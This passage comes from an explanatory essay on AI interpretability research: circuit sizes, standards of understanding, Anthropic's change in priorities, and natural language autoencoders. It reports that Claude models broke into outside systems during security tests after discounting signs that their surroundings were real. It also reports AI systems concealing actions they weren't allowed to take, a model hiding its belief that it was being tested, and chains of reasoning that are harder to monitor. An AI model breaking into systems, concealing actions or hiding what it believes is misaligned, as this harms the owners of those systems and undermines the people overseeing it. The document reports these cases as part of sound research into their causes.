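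The evidence of progress is more concrete. The two-names circuit contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 channels in total, and doesn't explain the MLPs. The circuits in weight-sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also tested these circuits somewhat more strictly, replacing everything outside them with averages over all the training text, whereas earlier work used averages over prompts for the same task. The author admits that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining existing ones.

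According to the author, researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of "full understanding". They can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much the model's performance drops. Every technique currently scores zero on the strictest tests, leaving plenty of room to improve. Measuring progress this way answers the complaint that ambitious work lacks feedback, but not the complaint about autoencoder scores. A rising score shows that an explanation is getting closer to the model, though researchers still have to decide how close is enough for a given purpose.

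Another commenter doubts that the goal is possible, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of it. Even if a person only needs to be able to answer any particular question given enough time, the commenter argues, to be sure of the answer they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious.

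A partial reply to the problem of the million-node graph is that the person who answers a question doesn't also have to check for hidden structure. A researcher could propose a ten-node summary for one question, and a computer could test it against the full graph under the relevant interventions. The researcher would grasp the summary and, if it passed, have good evidence that nothing omitted matters to that question. That evidence would still depend on which interventions were tried, unless someone could prove that the summary holds for all the relevant ones. There might also be no accurate ten-node summary. The full graph would then still be a correct explanation, but of a behaviour that people can't understand in de Regt's sense.

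### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also started describing, at several levels of abstraction, what models are thinking, and it still does basic science on how models think and generalise.

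Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings weaken the case for relying on the simplest methods. The investigation of Gemini's shutdown behaviour went quickly because the investigators could read the explanation, which may not be possible in future cases.

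*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are an example of description at a higher level. One language model turns an activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The researchers train the two models together to make the rebuilt activation accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

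A paragraph describing a whole activation is much easier to understand than a graph of its parts, but it meets fewer of the other requirements. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Even an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains information about the activation, which the model may not use. The team therefore checked its case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. The J-lens also describes activations in terms of concepts, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that a newer version more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

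### Explaining why a model misbehaved

Lindsey gives a second reason for the change. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and people want to know why. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision.

Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

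Explaining why the model broke in rather than stopped in one episode requires only the few factors that made the difference. Suppose investigators replay the episode 100 times from just before the break-in, and the model breaks in 40 times. They then repeat every run with the same random draws but weaken the internal signal that represents "this is a simulation", and the model breaks in 5 times. At least 35 of the 40 break-ins depended on that signal. If the investigators also have the random draws from the original episode, they can test that episode directly. The conclusion still depends on whether they found the right signal and changed nothing else important.

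The million-node graph would help them search for the signal, but they would still have to translate what they found into a claim about what the model represented as true. Lindsey emphasises that the public has to be able to follow the findings.

In other respects an investigation needs more than the graph. The misconfiguration was a cause of the break-ins, but a model-level explanation doesn't cover it because it lay outside the network. The graph also describes only the trained model. It might show that the model gives too little weight to signs that a system is real, but not which part of training caused this. Developers would want to know that to prevent it from happening again.

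### Definitions and priorities

The disagreement about the definition of understanding is mostly between the bare causal standard and the philosophers' accounts. Even with every fact in the million-node graph agreed, researchers who have the graph understand the behaviour by the causal standard but not by de Regt's, because they can't use it without calculating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept the graph as an explanation but would say that understanding also requires someone to grasp it. They also disagree with defenders of idealisation about whether a useful falsehood can be part of a good explanation.

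The laboratories disagree mainly about priorities. Nanda and colleagues say that their broader programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter. They don't claim that a method explains anything just because it works, and they would welcome complete reverse-engineering if it succeeded on an important task. *An Ambitious Vision* accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that it is worth attempting because success would bring large benefits.

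They favour different research partly because they have different expectations about when very powerful AI will arrive and how closely it will resemble current models. If it arrives soon and is similar, quick methods that work on current models are worth more. General knowledge is worth more if it arrives later or looks very different, and AI systems might then also do much of the work that full understanding requires. One critic of the DeepMind team objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its eventual uses. Nanda and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection in their post. They accepted that it might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they expected that too many already do.

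Researchers who agree on the goal can also differ about when to test their work against it. Nanda and colleagues want a concrete task early, usually within weeks. By their account, Lindsey prefers to explore a strange behaviour freely and uses such tasks mainly as a final check.
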